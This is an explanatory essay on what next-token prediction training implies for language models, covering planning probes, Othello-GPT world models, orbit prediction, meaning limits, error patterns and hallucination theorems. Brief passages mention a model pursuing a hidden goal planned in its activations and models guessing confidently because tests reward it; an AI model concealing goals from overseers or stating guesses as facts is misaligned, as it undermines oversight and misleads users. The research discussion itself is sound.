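In the steering experiments, changing the activations at the word "pain" to resemble those at "sick" may make the model behave as if it had read a different word. If so, the new rhyme shows that the model responds to the word it has to match, which is weaker evidence of forward planning than finding "rabbit" active before the line begins. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the rhyming word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

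Ma and Rui also tested their probes on general text. The probes could predict the next few tokens, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Eight tokens is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme in their couplets, so the models seem to carry information about text that far ahead only when the task requires it. A model might still represent the general topic of what comes next, which a probe for exact tokens would miss.

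### False first steps

Early plans may also change. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to write long lists of guesses at people's heights. The researchers could predict upcoming numbers from the models' activations, but much less accurately the further ahead the numbers were. Predictions eight tokens ahead became more accurate as the model wrote more.

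Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so it begins with a plan based on general habits. As more of its own, more familiar writing accumulates, the model moves to a plan that suits the task better. In a second experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 random numbers. When the true average was 10, the Llama model's first number averaged −1.9, although its later numbers moved toward 10. When it continued a list of its own numbers, its first new number averaged 9.4. The effect was smaller in the Qwen model.

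The study shows the correction more clearly than the planning. The models always chose their most likely token, which may have made the lists of heights repetitive and therefore easy to predict without a plan. The researchers didn't test whether changing the activations would change the later numbers. They also say the pattern may not hold for ordinary writing.

### Planning words and planning actions

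Together, these experiments suggest that some language models plan a few words ahead. Some models choose a noun before its article, and at least one has chosen the end of a line of poetry before starting the line. None of the experiments tests whether models can plan a course of action, which involves choosing a goal, working out which steps lead to it, comparing alternatives and changing the plan when a step fails.

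The evidence for long hidden plans is weak so far. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations at the end of the prompt. They often got the general subject right, but only 24 percent of their outlines shared even minimal details with the real ones. Hanna and Ameisen likewise saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models, but these were too weak for harder planning tasks, so the results are little evidence about the strongest current systems. They consider the subject worth monitoring because a model that could form elaborate plans in its activations might pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its text.

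They suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and a small model has easier ways to lower its loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the benefit of planning, as it does with path-star graphs, because the training text supplies "an" even if the model wrongly favored "a". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so planning might help it more.

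Maar and colleagues cite the more general objection that a system spending the same amount of time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. A fixed time per token does limit how much a model can work out before writing a single token. But the model does more computation with every token it writes, and it can write its plan down. If it first lists the steps of a task and then follows them, it can read the plan in its context instead of keeping it in its activations. How well a model plans rhymes in advance therefore may not show how good it is at strategy. Finding that out requires testing it on long tasks, where it has to act and deal with the results.

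## How much about the world can be learned by predicting text?

People who expect a lot from next-token prediction often argue that predicting a text well means modeling whatever produced it. They usually associate the argument with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a student who asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks silently before answering, and a transcript ends up on the internet. To predict the answer, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what they know about physics and how they will apply it. A model that could predict an original answer the first time it appeared would therefore be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

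Knowing physics would therefore lower the loss, but as with factoring, training may not produce the skill. Suppose only three of the answer's 200 tokens depend on physics, and each is a choice between two equally plausible words, such as "faster" and "slower". A model that learned how professors talk, but no physics, would then have a total loss only 3 × ln 2 nats higher than one that also knew the physics, or about 0.01 nats per token.

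Researchers have therefore tested whether prediction training produces world models. A world model is an internal representation of the things a text is about and how they behave, which the system uses to produce its output. Most of these tests use small artificial worlds in which the researchers know every fact.

### A board the model never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. On each turn, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A move that traps nothing is illegal. The record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so to know which moves are legal, you have to work out all the color changes.

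Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbors. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the random-move version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

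To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers removed all training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This cut out a quarter of all possible games, but a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. The best probe got about 1.7 percent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow outside a window that hears two players call out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players then find that the crow has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their board.

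The crow might not be using the seeds, just as some language models didn't use the rhymes that a probe could read at the line break. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe showed a different color for one disc. They then counted the model's errors on the altered board, both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for positions that legal play can never reach. The model couldn't have seen those unreachable positions in training, so it must have worked out the moves from the altered board.

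The simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed in these experiments. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified up to 99.6 percent of squares.

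Such a score could mislead if much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probe with a simplified board on which discs never change color. The probe closed 92 percent of the gap between that board and perfect accuracy, so the model represents the color changes. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers have found similar boards even in single-layer transformers.

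However, the model doesn't always work out the whole board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

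Training also seems to keep a world model only where it is useful. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. When a sequence of moves could belong to either game for a long time, the model kept track of both boards. In another pair, the second board was very rarely useful, and the model's representation of it degraded.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but limits the conclusion to Othello. This limit matters because Othello is an unusually favorable case. The model had 20 million game records, and nearly every prediction depended on the state of the board. In ordinary text, far fewer predictions depend on any one fact.

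### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much more than orbits:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

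Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a next-token predictor that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on.

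The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. If it had been relying on Newton's law, it should have needed few examples. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it further on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The same procedure found Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

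Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models by training them to output the whole board. The boards the models produced often contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The researchers concluded that a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to find the next move. This is compatible with the earlier probes, because a model can represent the board well and still favor legal moves when it learns a new task. Othello training also helped with some new tasks. For example, a transformer trained on Othello learned to tell which color had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training.

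A small test of chatbots gave similar results. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, along with 10 values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining values. They didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

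### Is the problem the model or the test?

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out as an unrelated symbol, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the original model and found it had learned only a rough map of space. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have calculated the force accurately.

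They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the models more robust. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they received. The table shows how well a simple probe could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Past positions in view | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
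| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

With 100 positions, the model could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done, but with only two it had to compute the force. Fitting an ellipse gave better forecasts because it was less sensitive to noise.

This is a problem for the claim that predicting something well requires modeling what produced it. Gravity produced the orbits in the simulation, but a model that fits ellipses predicted them better than one that calculates forces. Prediction training rewards knowledge of a cause only if that knowledge improves the predictions.

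Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault instead, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment using a simple probe, which left the weights unchanged. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe given only the raw positions. After fine-tuning, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's representations of speed and distance, which the researchers attribute to a narrow set of fine-tuning examples in which every star had the same mass.

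This suggests that the original model contained more physics than its answers showed. But the probe's estimates were still off by about a quarter on average, and Internò and colleagues didn't edit the activations to see whether the model used this information to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues had also asked whether the model would apply Newton's law to a new task, and a model can roughly represent force without applying the law that way.

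A November 2026 experiment shows that next-token training can miss physics that would improve a model's forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also trained some orbit models to estimate angular momentum, a measure of rotational motion that stays constant along each orbit. These models still generated positions by next-token prediction, without using the estimates. The average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and the extra task helped in all five pairs of training runs. But calculating the correct answers for this task required velocities and masses, which the models didn't otherwise receive. When the researchers gave this information to every model, the extra task helped in only three of the five pairs, so some of the benefit probably came from the information itself.

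These orbit experiments may understate what a model can learn from ordinary text. Fitting ellipses doesn't help predict a passage about tides or a falling stone, so training on varied text favors learning the general law more than training on orbits does. Ordinary text also includes textbooks that state the law, which the orbit models had to infer from positions.

### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect predictor can learn only what its training data allows it to infer. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. It observes the messages two people send each other but never the world they share. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, because meaning depends on what speakers intend and on the world outside language.

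This argument doesn't depend on next-token prediction. The octopus would have the same problem if it translated the messages into a code, sorted them by topic or filled in missing words.

Chalmers replies that text comes from a world that its writers have experienced, so training on it may connect a model to that world. He cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others in which training on text sometimes produced representations of color and space with the same structure as those produced by sensory training. Othello-GPT, like the octopus, received only messages, but it also recovered the layout of the board as far as that affects which moves are legal. It could not have learned from its data that the discs are black and white, not red and green.

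Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turned this kind of limit into a theorem in August 2026. In their account, a speaker has a meaning in mind and picks words that suit a context shared with the listener. The uncertainty facing someone who has only the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning, U the words and C the context. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when the context is known. It is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the uncertainty that only the context can remove.

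Suppose there are n possible meanings and some method guesses the right one with probability p. The theorem requires that

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(n − 1)

To get from the guess to the true meaning, you first find out whether the guess is right, which resolves H₂(p) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, you then find the right meaning among the other n − 1, which takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. Together, these steps must resolve all the uncertainty that remains after reading the words. If there are 12 possible meanings and the words leave half a bit of uncertainty on average, no method can be right more than about 94.5 percent of the time.

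Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorem on Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun that is clear from the situation. For example, someone might ask a friend "have chewing gum?" without the word for "you". They took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, of which 20.3 percent left out the pronoun. They passed each line through six language models with 2 to 14 billion weights, and trained a small network to identify the intended pronoun from the activations.

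Cheng and Cotterell calculated a ceiling of 0.94 for accuracy across all the lines. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 0.85, and the models did little better. Since 79.7 percent of the lines contain the pronoun, the baseline gets only about a quarter of the missing ones right. A score of 0.94 would mean getting about 70 percent of them right. The models were therefore well below the ceiling, though Cheng and Cotterell say that larger ones might come closer.

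The ceiling may be too low for a model that reads the whole line. The researchers count only 13 possible forms of an utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun, so they seem to ignore clues elsewhere in the line, such as the verb.

They also used a game in which a speaker describes one of three color chips to a listener. In the roughly 39,000 rounds they analyzed, the listener always picked the right chip. But "darkish red" covers many shades, and it is hard to tell which shade the speaker meant without seeing the three chips. The calculated ceiling for guessing within a set distance of the true color was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it.

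The theorem does not depend on how a system learned, so it would also apply to a system trained by reinforcement learning or to a person who had only the words. Three of the six models had also been trained on images, and the ceiling applied to them too. The theorem therefore supports LeCun and Browning's argument that the limit comes from language, not the argument that learning by next-token prediction limits a system.

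Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling applies only to a single utterance on its own, because they count earlier conversation as part of the context. A chatbot usually has that conversation, which often makes the missing pronoun obvious. The theorem is also only about what a speaker meant on one occasion, so it doesn't limit how much a system could learn about color or grammar from millions of texts.

How much the text leaves out depends on the subject. A list of the moves in an Othello game completely determines the board, and much of mathematics and computer code is similar. Text conveys less about the exact shade of a color or the tone of a remark. Developers can add some of what is missing and still train by next-token prediction, because tokens can also represent parts of images, sounds or measurements. For example, the models that learned to predict orbits were next-token predictors trained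 on data that contained no words.

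## What does the training objective correctly predict about a model?

The training objective can help predict where a model will make mistakes, though it doesn't set a limit on what the model can do. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, so biologists would expect them to have evolved a good memory for places. They do perform better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried seeds.

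In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to language models, calling it the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. They describe the problem that shaped a model in terms of the model's training task, training distribution and architecture. For a base model, the problem is to predict the next word of internet text with a neural network. They then work out what habits this problem would encourage and test whether models have them.

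McCoy and colleagues expect a language model to have trouble when people use it for tasks other than the next-token prediction that shaped it. They compare this to human back pain. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so standing upright strains the lower back. People can still walk upright, and McCoy and colleagues likewise claim only that one task is harder for a model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one.

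### Three predictions about errors

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A coded message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common that sentence is in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter anyway. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

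P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is the probability of the coded message if a given output is the right one. It should be zero for every wrong output, which would make the second term, the probability of the output by itself, irrelevant. But a network's estimates are rarely that precise, so several outputs remain possible, and the second term favors the more common ones.

In one test, the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose the model's decoding favored "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times more likely to end the sentence. Together, these figures favor "own" by 50 to 1. If the decoding had favored "owl" by 100,000 to 1, "owl" would have won by 100 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model actually multiplies these two terms, only that it should make the kinds of errors that the formula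 predicts.)

They made three predictions, which apply even to tasks with a single correct answer:

- **Output probability:** models do better when the correct answer is likely text.
- **Task frequency:** models do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally simple, because fewer examples leave their estimates less precise.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the input is likely text, but this matters less, because networks can often handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. It should matter most when a model needs to have learned something about that particular input, such as a person's birthday.

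McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model that does math as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". They use this description to predict which problems the model will get wrong, and the prediction could have failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly identified a shortcut in path-star graphs and checked whether models used it. Concluding from McCoy and colleagues' description alone that the model can't do math would be the redescription fallacy.

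*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that next-token training doesn't push models to reason algorithmically or track symbolic state, and that they often give fluent but incorrect answers as a result. But Othello-GPT learned to track the state of a board through next-token training, so the general claim is too strong. The claim also doesn't predict which problems a model will get wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether the objective caused a particular failure.

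### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For several tasks, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words to get very unlikely text, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | More likely or common | Less likely or common |
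|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Putting a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, or by 7/5 and adding 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Joining the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
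| Input | Encoding a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The first of the two formulas converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are common online. The second has no special use.

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), and web pages mention these two orders about equally often. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, which may explain why GPT-4 did worse at the reverse. Reverse alphabetical order might also just be harder, as it probably is for people.

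The results for different shifts are even harder to explain by difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right with each of these three shifts, and fewer than 3 percent with any other. When it couldn't decode a message, it sometimes wrote a famous sentence instead. For one message with a shift of 10, it wrote the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This also fits the formula, because a model that gets little information from the input has to rely on which text is common.

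Some results didn't fit so well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. When models counted words or letters, more probable inputs sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt slightly. A later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, though it still did especially well with a shift of 13.

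According to the later version, next-token prediction probably isn't the only objective that would produce these effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favor likely text, and any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks. So the experiments support using a model's training to anticipate its errors, but they don't show that predicting one token at a time causes those errors.

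### Which effects persist in newer models?

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. It was almost equally accurate at joining the first letters of words (100 percent) and the second letters (99.9 percent).

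But the probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 92 percent for the most likely sentences to 47 percent for the least likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

The effect of task frequency had shrunk, but the tests might have been too easy to reveal it. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When decoding shift ciphers, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 if the sentences were likely, but better with 13 if they were less likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first letters, though its accuracy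 was nearly identical.

The formula predicts this pattern. As a model gets better at a task, its answer depends more on the input and less on how common the text is. On a harder version of the task, the model is less certain, and common text has a greater advantage again.

McCoy and colleagues credit o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and the remaining effects to next-token training, which they assume it also had. This explanation risks fitting almost any result, since one could credit either stage of training. The harder tests reduce that risk because o1 could have done equally well on the common and rare versions.

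Later studies have found similar signs, though they weren't designed to test these predictions. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that on one set of cipher problems with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36 percent exactly right with natural text and 20 percent with random text. In another example, GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3 and answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It had replaced a meaningless string with a similar English word, much as GPT-4 had replaced "owl" with "own".

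*Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-5.1 text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, with each letter replaced by another. They asked it to decipher the text and then translate it into English. The model consistently guessed that the original language was English, even though English text wouldn't have needed translating. It may have favored the most common language in its training data, but the mention of English in the instructions might also have influenced it.

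These scores come from older models, and a current system may do much better. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run code, which can decode any shift cipher exactly, however unusual the message.

### Deriving a rate of false statements

A model can't work out someone's birthday from their name by reasoning, so if it has never seen the date, it can only guess or say it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

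Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate of such errors from the objective of matching the distribution of text. They first consider an easier task, in which a system sees a statement and only has to judge whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random errors. To turn a language model into a judge, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

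error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's output is false, and |V| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own statements are above the threshold and how often real ones are.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 percent of the people it has to write about and, for everyone else, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. For people whose birthdays it has learned, the model classifies every statement correctly. For the others, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it classifies the true dates as invalid. These true dates make up 10 percent of the test (half of 20 percent), so the misjudgment rate is 0.10. In this example δ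 is zero, and the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 1/364, or 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.95 percent.

The argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that if it isn't, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaling would lower the loss. Training should therefore remove most of this miscalibration, provided the model can make this simple adjustment. In tests before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

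Most texts that mention a birthday give the date, and the training objective rewards matching those texts, so a model writes dates even when it has no way to know them. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would have a high loss.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has never seen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, about 20 percent of the birthdays drawn next will probably be new. The model should therefore get at least about 20 percent wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, the largest being about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million training examples. It applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could use to infer one from another. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must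 Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include prompts or the option to say "I don't know".

Better models can avoid other errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out first. This works because the letters are in the question, whereas a model would have to look up a birthday it hasn't seen.

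Kalai and colleagues write that the theorem applies to any method of fitting a distribution of text, not only next-token prediction, and that generating words one by one is no more significant here than the fact that people speak that way. False statements are still avoidable under the theorem, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". The theorem implies that such a program must be badly calibrated as a model of text, which would matter to a base model's training but not to most users.

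### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of getting a date right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give some. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will tend to reward guessing.

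Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the threshold is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say "I don't know". A model that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point on average by answering.

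This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Guessing certainly raises the expected score on a test that doesn't penalize errors, but how much this contributes to chatbots' false statements is an empirical question. One could answer it by training otherwise identical models with and without penalties for errors.

### Different answers to the same question

Dragonevskiy argued in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (September 2026) that a base model perfectly trained on text by people who disagree would give inconsistent answers to the same question in different contexts, and that making the model larger wouldn't help.

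The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone who accepts them all. Suppose half of a corpus comes from an author who says that a painting is a forgery, and half from one who says it is genuine. The first author writes formally 80 percent of the time and casually 20 percent, and the second does the reverse. A formal text therefore has an 80 percent chance of being the first author's, so a model with the lowest possible training loss must give "forgery" a probability of 80 percent in a formal context and 20 percent in a casual one.

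Suppose someone bets against the model using tickets that pay a dollar if the painting is a forgery. They buy one ticket at the casual price of 20 cents and sell another at the formal price of 80 cents. The payouts on the two tickets cancel whether or not the painting is a forgery, so they keep 60 cents. In general, if the preferred styles have probabilities of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ.

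Style is evidence of who wrote a training text, so it's reasonable for the model to use it when predicting those texts. But a user's choice of style isn't evidence about the painting. Dragonevskiy describes the problem as a mismatch between simulating writers, which the loss rewards, and answering questions, which users want. A larger model would only get closer to 80 and 20 percent. Dragonevskiy proposes adding a term to the loss that compares the model's answers to the same question in two contexts, which the current loss never does.

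The proof covers only this simplified corpus and a model that predicts it perfectly. It doesn't establish how strongly style and opinion are linked in real text, or whether the inconsistency persists after post-training. Developers might be able to avoid the problem without changing the training, for example by having software rewrite every question in one standard style before it reaches the model.

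Dragonevskiy would also like models to give a range of probabilities when they are unsure, and suggests training that penalizes ranges that are too wide or too narrow. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the width of the range would come to match the uncertainty that the evidence justifies, but the paper doesn't prove this.

Dragonevskiy tested four post-trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for all of them. Guaranteed profit is the amount a bettor could be sure of winning by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's probabilities within a single question format, such as when the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. The medians were between 0 and 0.024, which met the condition for abandoning the project.

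Dragonevskiy then examined the results more closely and found larger inconsistencies between formats. Betting on the difference between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question made an average profit of 0.151 per unit staked against the smallest model. The profit didn't fall steadily with size: it was 0.021 against a model with 3 billion weights from the same family and 0.064 against one with 7 billion. This fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding a matching pattern afterward doesn't test it. The two formats also differed in language, so the models might just have been worse at Russian.

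A further experiment trained the smallest model with a penalty for inconsistent answers and a term rewarding accurate probabilities. The average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained without either, and factual accuracy was about the same. The accuracy term alone didn't reduce the profit, so the penalty was responsible. But consistent answers can still be false. In an earlier experiment without the accuracy term, some models became consistent by giving every claim a probability of 50 percent, or by being confident regardless of the facts.

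The method was less reliable with 7 billion weights. The profit fell by slightly less than the planned factor of two, and one of the four runs lost much of its factual accuracy. Four later runs with different settings avoided that loss, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

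## What do human cases show about skill learned or exercised through words?

Both sides of the argument about language models can find examples in history. Some commanders supposedly learned war from books, while some strategists supposedly lost because they knew war only from books.

Human examples tend to conflate learning a skill from words alone, without practice or first-hand experience, with exercising a skill through words alone. A retired boxer who coaches from a chair exercises the skill through words but learned it in the ring. Someone who learned baking from a cookbook still works with dough. A base model learns from text and acts by producing text, so a human case is a close parallel only if the person both learned and exercised the skill through words alone. It also matters whether anyone has shown that the skill came from words or has only said so.

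### Generals who studied

In 74 BCE Rome gave Lucius Lucullus the command against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea. Cicero writes in the *Academica*, a philosophical dialogue from 45 BCE, that Lucullus had spent his youth in the law courts and then held a peaceful post in the province of Asia, now western Turkey. According to Cicero, Lucullus left Rome a novice, questioned experts and read military history on the journey, and "arrived in Asia a made general". Cicero credits his extraordinary memory for facts, and adds that a mind like this did not need the training that experience gives.

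Plutarch's *Life of Lucullus*, written about 150 years later, casts doubt on this account, which would otherwise be a nearly perfect case of a practical skill learned from words. It describes a good deal of earlier fighting. Lucullus served in the Marsic War, between Rome and its Italian allies, and "gave many proofs of courage and understanding". The Roman general Sulla then sent him to fetch warships from Egypt and Libya. He sailed in midwinter with six small vessels through enemy-controlled seas and lost most of them to pirates. After collecting a new fleet, he learned at Cyprus that the enemy was lying in wait. He hauled his ships ashore and wrote to nearby cities asking for winter quarters, as if he meant to stay, then launched suddenly when the wind was right and escaped to Rhodes.

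Lucullus then defeated Mithridates' ships in two sea battles. In one, he sailed with Damagoras, a Rhodian captain with long experience in naval war. When the enemy flagship tried to ram them, Damagoras swung the ship around and backed water, so the blow did no harm. Later, Lucullus besieged Mytilene. He sailed away in full view, crept back, and ambushed the townspeople when they came out to plunder his camp. All this happened years before the voyage on which, according to Cicero, he learned to be a general.

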